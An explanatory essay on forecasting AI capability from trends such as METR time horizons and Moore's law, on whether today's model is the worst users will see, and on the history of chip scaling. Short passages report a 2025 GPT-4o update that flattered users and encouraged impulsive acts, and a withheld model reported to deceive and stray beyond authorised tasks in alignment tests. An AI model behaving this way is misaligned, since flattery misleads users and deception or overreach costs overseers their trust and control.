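# Extrapolating from Moore's law and capability trends to judge how much AI will improve

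## What the argument claims

People commonly judge how good artificial intelligence (AI) will become by extrapolating from past progress. They take a record of improvement, such as rising test scores or a growing list of things AI systems can do, and project it forward. They often appeal to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

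In conversation, the argument usually comes up when someone points out an AI failure and someone else replies that the next model will fix it. That reply has often been right. Image generators were notorious for malformed hands until March 2023, when a new version of Midjourney mostly drew hands with five fingers, according to Hyperallergic's *AI Image Generators Finally Figured Out Hands*. In the same year, an AI-generated clip of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti became an informal test of AI video, because his face was blurred and the spaghetti never reached his mouth. Dawn's *AI has finally perfected Will Smith ‘eating spaghetti’* (2025) reported that video generators now passed the test.

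One such reply led to a bet, which the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). In June 2022 Alexander asked DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. The pictures caught the general idea but got the arrangement wrong. Alexander expected such faults to disappear with "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor replied that the pictures were wrong because these systems fundamentally lack an internal model of the world, and the two bet $100 on it.

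### Three claims in one reply

"The next model will fix it" can mean at least three things. The lower-bound claim is that future AI will be at least as good as today's. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick gives new users the popular form of this claim as a rule, "Assume this is the worst AI you will ever use" (quoted in Stanford GSB, 2024). The rate claim is that AI will keep improving about as fast as it has so far. The threshold claim is that AI will be able to do a specific thing by a specific date.

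These claims require very different amounts of support. The lower-bound claim requires only a reason to think that abilities, once gained, will not be lost. It would be true even if all progress stopped tomorrow and every later model drew hands exactly as badly as the present one. The rate claim requires a record of improvement and a reason to expect it to continue. Predicting that models will draw hands properly by next year also requires knowing how far the current model is from doing so and whether general improvement will fix this particular fault.

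Writers can slide from one claim to another without noticing. Within a few lines, a Big Think article on Mollick's rule moves from "the worst AI you'll ever use" to the claim that AI will only get better, then to a capability doubling time of five to nine months, and then to a comparison with Moore's law. The rule doesn't support any of the later claims.

Alexander's bet shows that a threshold claim can be right even when the estimate of the rate is wrong. Under its terms, the best image generator available on 1 June 2025 would get ten attempts at each of five prompts, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one picture was right in every detail. He announced victory after three months, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), based on images from Google's Imagen, but professional data labellers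 judged that the images satisfied only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 the labellers credited DALL-E 3 with two. OpenAI's GPT-4o did not get all five until June 2025, when the agreed judge declared the bet won. The threshold claim held because the deadline was generous, but the expectation of "a few months" was out by two years or more.

### Models, training and tests

A model here is a program that has learned from data how to produce text, images or other output, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system people use, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run a model.

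Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Language models learn at this stage mostly by predicting text. Then, in reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward automatically. A reasoning model is trained this way to work through a problem step by step before it answers. It needs extra compute each time someone uses it, but it does much better on hard problems in mathematics, science and code.

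Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date. Many benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers, which is awkward to extrapolate because it stops at 100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to more than 86% in 2024, so it cannot double again however much models improve.

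Partly for this reason, much of the debate now concerns the time horizon, a measure with no upper limit. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes successfully half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put GPT-2 (2019) at two seconds and o3 (2025) at 110 minutes, and found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months in between.

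### What doubling does to a date

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, whereas linear growth adds the same amount each period. If an exponentially growing quantity starts at *A* and has a doubling time *d* (the time it takes to double), it reaches *A* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after time *t*.

On an ordinary chart, this gives a curve that stays near the bottom and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal heights to equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two takes as much room as the step from one hour to two. An exponential grows by the same factor in every equal interval of time, so on this scale it is a straight line. The base-2 logarithm of the quantity is log₂ *A* + *t*/*d*, which has slope 1/*d*. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means that the doubling time has changed. *The METR Chart and Exponential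 AI Progress* (Fox, 2026), an explainer for policymakers, uses the logarithmic version of METR's chart to show a steepening in 2024 that is hard to see on the ordinary one.

Suppose the best AI systems can complete tasks that take people one hour. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, because people do not work around the clock, so reaching one-month tasks would take log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings. That would take about 52 months if the doubling time is seven months, or 30 months if it is four.

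METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision of the original measurements, puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at almost exactly one hour. Counting from there, models would reach month-long tasks in the middle of 2029 at the slower rate and in the second half of 2027 at the faster one. That 22-month gap comes from a modest disagreement about the rate. Both rates have a basis in the same record, since METR calculated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. At 89 days, models would reach month-long tasks at the end of 2026.

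Errors in the starting point change the projection far less than errors in the doubling time. If the true level were half an hour instead of an hour, the projection would need one more doubling, which would take seven months at the slow rate and four at the fast one. Kwa and colleagues give a similar example that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. Halving that horizon delays the projected date for month-long tasks by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

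The forecast date also depends on how a "month-long" task is defined. Fox starts from a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, doubles it every seven months, and predicts that AI will reach month-long tasks in 2029. That date fits a calendar month of about 720 hours. With METR's working month, the same assumptions about AI progress give the spring of 2028, more than a year earlier.

### What a projection takes for granted

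Anyone who predicts a future AI ability from a past trend has to assume that the measure stays the same, that the growth keeps following the same kind of curve, that the causes of the growth continue, and that the measure tracks what people care about.

METR's revision shows how much an estimated trend can depend on keeping the same measure. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured a smaller, largely overlapping set of models. Its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new collection better, which may well be true.

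Researchers disagree about whether the trend is an exponential or an S-curve, which rises ever faster up to an inflection point and then ever more slowly towards a ceiling. The two look much alike early on. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and places the inflection point in the past. METR objects, in the notes to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it has seen no slowdown, and that an S-curve fitted only to its rising part can give wildly different ceilings after small changes in the data. This is a fair objection to the particular ceiling, but it doesn't establish that there is no ceiling.

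A trend line doesn't show what is causing the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale, finds the frontier rising by 0.55 units a year and projects another 1.65 units over the three years to October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive and warns that it would fail if the drivers of the trend changed. Kwa and colleagues name several possible changes, including limits on compute, which could slow the growth, and AI that does AI research, which could speed it up. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes investment and scaling will continue, and they list what could stop them, including tight credit and a public backlash.

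Readers most easily overlook the assumption that the measure tracks what people care about. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates from the seven-month doubling of time horizons to conclude that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The paper adds that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. A more basic problem is that the figure is based on growth in the length of certain software tasks. A programmer who can finish a month-long project is better than one who can finish only an hour-long task, but few people would call the first programmer 167 times as capable.

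Alexander's bet raises the same question. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that the win showed mastery of composition, the ability to build a scene correctly out of its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene, with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear among the figures on a stage, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander himself had found a long prompt that it couldn't handle. Image models have still improved since 2022, as Marcus grants, but these failures show that passing the five prompts did not establish a general ability to compose images.

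### Why a trend is evidence at all

Trends are worth considering even though extrapolating them requires many assumptions. From GPT-2 to o3, the time horizon grew more than 3,000-fold, through nearly twelve doublings and several changes in how developers built their models. Someone who expects the growth to stop next year needs a reason why it would stop then, when it did not stop in any of the previous six years. Alexander reasoned this way in 2022, when he wrote that a plateau at Imagen's level would surprise him, though it was by no means impossible, and the images did keep improving.

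A regularity supports much better predictions when its cause is known. Suppose a pan of water on a stove has been warming by eight degrees a minute and is now at 84 °C. Based on the readings alone, the best guess is that it will reach 124 °C in five minutes. A cook who knows that the burner is heating the water and is still on has better grounds for expecting the next degree of warming. The cook also knows that at sea level the water will stop getting hotter at about 100 °C, which can't be inferred from the readings so far.

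Some causes of AI progress can also be checked independently of the scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on studies of chip manufacturing, energy and investment to judge that the compute used for the largest models could keep growing at its present pace until about 2030. This is a reason to expect further improvement that charts of past results can't provide. But compute is an input, so its growth supports a forecast of ability only to the extent that more compute keeps producing better models.

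## Is today's model the worst AI will ever be?

The best AI that anyone can build will almost certainly never be worse than today's best, because an ability is hard to lose once someone has achieved it. It is much less certain that the product a particular person uses will be at least as good next month.

### Where the slogan comes from

The best-known version is the last of four principles for working with AI in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* (2024), which calls it "hard for a lot of us to grasp", according to Lynch Insights' *Co-Intelligence*, a page of a reader's highlights. Big Think concludes from it that AI will probably get better at the tasks it already does well, and that the tasks it fails at are worth trying again. Trying again usually takes a few minutes, so this is good advice even if improvement is likely but not certain.

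The idea is older than the book. The YouTube channel Two Minute Papers had a similar catchphrase, "two more papers down the line". In a transcript on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the narrator applies it to a robot hand from OpenAI that solved a Rubik's cube about 60% of the time in simpler cases and 20% in the hardest. The narrator was confident about the next two papers because of a bold claim about the rate of progress, that the first steps towards solving a problem are "almost always the hardest".

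Executives at AI companies have used the slogan to look past the faults of their own products. Asked about OpenAI's finances at Stanford in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best" and GPT-4 "the dumbest model any of you will ever, ever have to use" (STVP, *Is Developing AI Worth the Money*, 2024). In April 2025 Lenny's Newsletter featured OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, and summarized his view that today's models are "the worst you'll ever use for the rest of your life". The newsletter links this view to exponential gains in ability and to a policy of designing products around abilities that are only just emerging. A company that follows this policy is betting that models will improve fast enough, because its product won't work if the next model is merely no worse than this one.

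### Why ability is hard to lose

A trained model consists of numbers, called weights, that a computer can store and copy exactly. Training a large model takes months, but after that the developer needs only disk space to keep it. If a new model turns out worse, its developer can go back to the old one. Researchers also publish many of their methods, so others could rebuild much of what one company lost. Some developers release their models' weights and cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

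Other technologies lack this protection. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and five decades later nobody had done it again. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini uses this example to show how progress can stop when funding stops. The example also shows that an ability can be lost, since moon landings depend on an industry that someone has to keep paying for. Running a stored AI model requires only enough chips and electricity.

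The frontier could still fall in principle. A company might delete its best model before anyone else had matched it, or governments might ban the strongest models and enforce the ban. People would still know how to train such models, so the loss would probably be temporary unless the ban lasted.

### Why the record never falls on a chart

Charts of the frontier would not turn down even if most new models were worse than the old ones. If model *i* has score *s*ᵢ and release date *r*ᵢ, the frontier at time *t* is

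*F*(*t*) = max { *s*ᵢ : *r*ᵢ ≤ *t* }.

The frontier is a running maximum of model scores, like a world record in athletics. A new model can raise it or leave it unchanged but cannot lower it, because the old scores stay in the set. A rise in the frontier is evidence of progress, but it never falls simply because of how it is defined.

The research group Epoch AI publishes data that show how much the maximum leaves out. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Of the 58 models in its table that developers released between January and mid-August 2026, only four set a new record. Many of the others were small or cheap models that nobody intended as record-breakers, but some followed a stronger model from the same company:

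| Earlier model | ECI (90% interval) | Later model | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.9 (116.0–124.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 143.0 (139.6–145.8) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 (none given) | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 149.6 (148.6–150.8) |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 143.6 (141.6–146.2) |
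| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) |

Apart from GPT-5.5 Instant, the later models scored lower by margins that measurement error could explain, so they may not be worse, but their scores show no sign of improvement. GPT-5.5 Instant came out twelve days after GPT-5.5 and scored 15 points lower, slightly below the record from March 2025.

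Measurement error also pushes the record upwards. Suppose ten models are equally good, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 2.3 points too high. With a hundred such models it will be almost 3.8 points too high, so the record would rise as companies released more models, even if none was better than the last. This can't account for much of the ECI's 36-point rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, but it is a good reason to ignore records set by small margins, such as GPT-5 Pro's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.

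The same data support Altman's remark. Every OpenAI model in the table released after May 2024, including the small ones, scores above the original GPT-4. GPT-4o mini is the closest, at 126.9 against 126.2, a smaller gap than Altman's "by a lot" implies, but the larger models soon scored far higher than GPT-4.

The best models that no company can withdraw score somewhat below the frontier. When DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest score, 142.7. R1 scores 139.7. Anyone who downloaded R1 can keep that level of capability for as long as they can run the model, whereas o1 users depend on OpenAI continuing to offer it.

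### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Most people use AI through a service that its owner can change at any time. In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to confirm this. The researchers gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, the same questions, including whether a given number was prime. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

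All 500 numbers in the test were prime, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They ran the test again with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. Neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime. Even when the March version listed all the divisors it needed to try, it gave an answer without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of a loss of capability, meaning what the model can do with the right prompt.

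Chen and colleagues later revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. This seems to answer the objection, since a model that calls every number prime would get only 50% on a balanced test.

But the new composites were mostly easy. About two thirds of the composite numbers in that range are even or end in 5. A model that looked only at the last digit, calling those numbers composite and all others prime, would score about 84% on average, which is what the March version scored. Narayanan and Kapoor had deliberately used composites with no factor below 30, where this shortcut doesn't help. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the shortcut, and Chen and colleagues thought the reasoning was mostly sound in the eight answers they examined by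 hand. Still, 84% on this test is weak evidence that the March model could test for primes.

The study's other mathematical task separates capability from behaviour more clearly. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy" numbers lay in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Between the March and June versions, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average answer shrank from 2,164 characters to 10. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which the March version wrote out and the June version mostly didn't. The gains that Chen and colleagues report from this request imply that, without it, the March version got about 27% and the June version about 32%. So the June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had mostly stopped writing out the working that produced correct answers.

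Narayanan and Kapoor therefore have the stronger argument about capability. They also grant that the distinction is little comfort to users whose prompts have stopped working. OpenAI let developers keep using a dated version of a model for only a few months before they had to move to a newer one. Someone who preferred the March GPT-4 would lose access to it when OpenAI retired it, even if the company kept the weights. The programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker and suspected that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. But he objected to building software on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways" (Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*).

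Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is also out of date. They argued that capabilities come from pretraining, which developers don't repeat for an existing model, and that later fine-tuning mostly brings those capabilities out or suppresses them. Developers now build much of a reasoning model's skill after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, so an update at that stage could plausibly weaken a skill, not just hide it.

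### Updates, bugs and settings

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

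The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. A chart of the measures OpenAI used to decide on the launch would have shown progress, even though the new model was more sycophantic.

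The withdrawal partly supports the lower-bound claim, because OpenAI still had the earlier version and could restore it in about a day. But the company had to notice the problem first, and a less obvious fault can last much longer.

Bugs in Anthropic's systems made its Claude models worse for weeks in August and September 2025, although the models' weights were unchanged. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one bug that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Another bug sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A third could make the system discard the most probable next word.

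Anthropic's tests missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand, but a decline affects users in much the same way whatever its cause.

Something similar happened again in spring 2026, this time because of deliberate changes as well as a bug. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce delays. On 26 March a bug began deleting the model's earlier reasoning during a session, which made it seem forgetful. On 16 April Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions, and the quality of its code fell, according to LeadDev. Anthropic reversed that instruction after four days. Users had complained for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*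 (2026), and the model's weights had again stayed the same. Benchmarks would not have detected the decline unless someone had run them through Claude Code itself.

A more capable model can also be less trustworthy than its developer wants. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included deception and straying beyond authorised tasks. Because OpenAI held the model back, its customers did not get a worse product in this respect. The claim that today's products are a lower bound therefore depends partly on companies choosing to hold back such models, and OpenAI made the opposite choice in April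 2025.

### Which model answers

A single product name can cover several models of very different ability, so a product can get worse from one message to the next. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT chose between models automatically. Willison quotes Mollick, who wrote the slogan, complaining that unless people paid and knew which version to select, they would sometimes get the best AI available and "sometimes get one of the worst", even within one conversation.

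The 15-point ECI gap between GPT-5.5 and the weaker GPT-5.5 Instant equals about thirteen months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. If a service switches a user from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Instant, that user loses about a year of progress, even though the best models have not become worse.

Safeguards can have the same effect for particular requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. There can be good reasons for this, since a model that is better at finding security flaws is also better at helping an attacker. But a legitimate security researcher whose questions trigger the safeguards may get less help from the new product than they would expect from its benchmark scores, and possibly less than from an older product with looser rules.

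A company can also keep a model available but put it out of reach by charging more or lowering usage limits. During the Claude Code bug of March 2026, customers used up their allowances faster than they expected, so the same subscription bought them less work, and the quality of that work also fell.

### What the lower-bound claim does and does not support

The claim is safest when it is about one fixed ability, measured the same way each time, in the best model that someone still has and can afford to run. If it is about what a particular person can use, the model must also stay available at a price they can pay, and safeguards must not block their work. If it is about whether AI is better overall, people have to agree on which qualities count. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering shows how a model can become less honest while gaining approval.

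Even in its safest form, the claim is compatible with any rate of improvement, including none. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 held the record from 14 March 2023 until 29 February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus passed it by 0.3 points. Anyone who made the claim during those fifty weeks would have been right, even though the record did not move. The claim was just as true from September 2024 to June 2026, when the record rose by about 14 points a year.

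In March 2025, Carlini described two futures that differ even more. He thought language models might surpass human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years. He also thought that in five years they might be cheaper and better only in ordinary ways. Today's model is the worst AI in both futures, so the slogan doesn't help predict which one will happen.

### Does the slogan excuse present faults?

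The technology writer Ed Zitron thinks that promises of improvement let enthusiasts avoid discussing what AI does now. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, he complains that they point to something "just on the horizon" without defining it or saying when it will arrive. He advises answering anyone who begins a sentence with "AI will" by asking what AI can do today, then getting them to agree to a date and holding them to it. He also argues that customers have no duty to work out why a product might one day be useful to them.

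This is right about decisions people have to make now. If a chatbot invents a reference in a report someone sends today, a more accurate chatbot next year will not correct the copy already sent. An employer choosing a tool for this month's work should judge the tools on sale this month. Altman's answer at Stanford is the sort of reply Zitron has in mind, because the questioner asked about money and Altman talked about the next models.

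Zitron's account of the present was less reliable. He wrote in 2025 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, "don't work at all". By then METR had already estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 on software tasks at well over an hour. He could fairly have called agents unreliable, but the programmers who complained about Claude Code the following spring depended on the agent enough to notice when it got worse.

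Carlini's experience shows how ignoring improvement can mislead someone. He researched language models between 2018 and 2021 but regarded them as "fun toys" with no practical use, a view he kept through GPT-2, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. By 2025 he was using language models extensively in his work and wrote that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong". He now distinguishes between what models "can not" do and what they "currently do not" do, because a present failure is often not evidence that models can't do something. That is also the best defence of Mollick's rule, which at least prompts people to check again.

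Carlini wants sceptics to write down in advance the least impressive demonstration that would change their minds. He offered to write a paper with anyone who had a set of tasks that were trivial for people but that they believed near-future models could not solve, and he gave the models a 70% chance of winning. Zitron wants optimists to name a date. Alexander and Vitor had named both a task and a date in 2022, so a judge could eventually say who had won.

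## Why Moore's law lasted, and how it slowed

Moore's law began as a forecast by Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a maker of integrated circuits. These are chips that carry several transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component would rise from about 50 in 1965 to 65,000 by 1975.

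### What Moore projected

Moore's forecast was about the cost per component. A simple chip costs about the same to make whether it holds five components or ten, so adding components at first makes each one cheaper. But a chip with more components is more likely to have a fatal defect, and past some point the cost of discarding defective chips outweighs the saving. According to Tuomi's critical history *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the number of components at which each was cheapest rose from about 10 in 1962 to about 50 in 1965. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965.

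Placing more transistors side by side on a chip added much less risk of failure than it would have if each transistor failed independently. In that case, if each transistor had a 10% chance of failing, all eight transistors on a chip would work only 43% of the time. But defects take up space, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains, so a single flaw can ruin two neighbouring transistors at once.

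Moore had little data on the rate. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The last point came from a product that Fairchild had not yet released, according to a history of the law (Mollick, 2006). Starting with one component in 1959 and doubling every year for sixteen years gives 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which matches Moore's figure for 1975.

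Moore also had reasons for his forecast that did not depend on the chart. Existing methods could place components two thousandths of an inch apart, and at that spacing 65,000 would fit into a quarter of a square inch. Meeting the forecast would require a lot of engineering but no new science.

### The revision of 1975

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) examined what had caused his trend. He estimated that the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold since 1959 and that finer lines had increased the density of components about 32-fold. Together these explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the chip on gaps between components.

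Larger chips and finer lines contributed factors of 20 and 32, or 4.3 and five doublings, and cleverness contributed a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. Because the factors multiply, the doublings add, which makes about sixteen in sixteen years. Moore thought that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced 9.3 doublings, or one every 1.7 years. He forecast that by the end of the decade components per chip would double about every two years.

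The curve showed no sign of bending, but Moore predicted a slowdown because he knew what was driving the growth. He was partly wrong about how it would happen. He expected a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, to use up the remaining gains from clever design over the next few years, but these memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. According to Mollick, the slowdown then came almost immediately, so chips of the late 1970s held fewer components than Moore had forecast, although the number was doubling at the pace he had predicted.

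Whether Moore's original prediction came true depends on how one counts components. His example for 1975 was a charge-coupled memory of 16,384 bits. Tuomi notes that Moore plotted it at roughly 32,000 components but calculated as if it had 64,000, and that Intel soon stopped making it, so it was probably not the cheapest kind of chip. These criticisms of the evidence are fair, but on a trend that doubles every year, an error of a factor of two amounts to one year in ten.

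### Why the pace held

In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM showed why shrinking a transistor improved it in several ways at once. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the number of switches per second. If engineers divide all the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by *k*, capacitance falls by a factor of *k*, voltage squared falls by a factor of *k*², and the transistor can switch *k* times as fast. Its power therefore falls by a factor of *k*², as does its area.

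This relationship, called Dennard scaling, meant that smaller transistors produced no more heat per square millimetre. With *k* at about 1.4, a chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors, each running 40% faster, on the same total power. Moore had made a similar point in 1965 when he considered whether crowded chips would overheat. The Intel executive David House combined the growth in transistor counts and speed and concluded that chip performance would double about every 18 months. People have attributed that figure to Moore ever since.

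The industry also had to find a use for so many transistors. Moore later admitted that between 1965 and 1968 companies had failed to design products as complex as the chips they could make. They then found uses in pocket calculators and memory chips. A memory chip took little work to design because it repeats one simple cell thousands of times, and customers bought nearly all the memory that manufacturers could supply. Microprocessors, the general-purpose chips that run personal computers, moved much of the remaining design work to programmers.

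Companies that missed the expected date then lost sales to competitors. Memory chips from different companies were interchangeable, so the first company to sell a new generation could expand production and cut its prices before rivals arrived. Between 1976 and 1979, Japan's government put $250 million into a joint research programme with five electronics companies. On the 64-kilobit generation, American companies tried out techniques they would need for the next generation and ran into delays, while Japanese companies improved an existing design and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983, Japanese companies had three quarters of world sales. Mollick argues that in earlier years the American delays would simply have slowed the whole trend.

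A widely known forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Moore first intended his forecast to encourage customers to design computers around the newest chips, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*. From the 1990s, the industry published roadmaps in which experts listed the technical problems companies would have to solve by each date. A chipmaker can't print finer lines until other companies supply good enough lenses, light sources and chemicals, and a shared timetable gave each company some assurance that the others would be ready.

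Tuomi rejects the popular story that chip companies had to obey Moore's law to survive, and credits the industry's unusual economic conditions instead. The early history partly supports him. Moore himself said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it", so it can't explain the growth before then. Mollick's account of the 1980s is more persuasive, since it rests on what happened to particular companies that were late. Even in that account, the pressure came from competitors, and companies mostly used the forecast to judge what pace to expect.

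### What each doubling cost

Keeping up the pace took more and more people. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that doubling the density of chips at the usual pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate had stayed about the same, research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

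One objection is that nobody should have expected a different result. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on a version of the research that found a 25-fold increase in researchers, points out that density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s. The latest doubling therefore added about 32 million times as much density as the first. By that measure, each researcher achieved over a million times more, so it seems perverse to call this a decline.

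The objection is reasonable as a point about the word "productivity", but it doesn't help anyone extrapolate the doubling, because the steady trend depended on exponential growth in research effort, which a chart of density doesn't show. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, the workforce needed to keep density doubling every two years doubles after about five doublings of density. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, five doublings later it would have had only half the workforce it needed, and a doubling would have taken about four years.

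Factories became more expensive too. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. By 2015 a new one cost about $14 billion. Transistors could still get cheaper, because the number on each chip quadrupled over the same four years. A factory making the same number of chips therefore cost half as much per transistor. But a company had to pay for the whole factory before it could sell any chips from it. In the mid-1980s Intel had a leading design for a one-megabit memory chip, but Moore recalled that it would have needed $400 million of new facilities to produce the chip on a competitive scale. Nobody in the business was making money, so Intel left that market.

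### How it slowed

Dennard scaling broke down around 2005. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with the size, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. They could still make transistors smaller, but running them ever faster would have overheated the chip. Manufacturers instead put several processors on each chip, which speeds up a program only if it can divide its work among them. (The arithmetic in AI models divides unusually well.)

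Improvements in computers' energy efficiency have slowed since about 2000. The researcher Jonathan Koomey found in 2010 that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, a trend that started before integrated circuits existed. In 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found that the doubling time since 2000 had been about 2.6 years. Over a decade, efficiency grows about 83-fold at the older rate and about 14-fold at the newer one. Some products have improved faster than the newer average. AMD's mobile processors, for example, became almost 32 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020.

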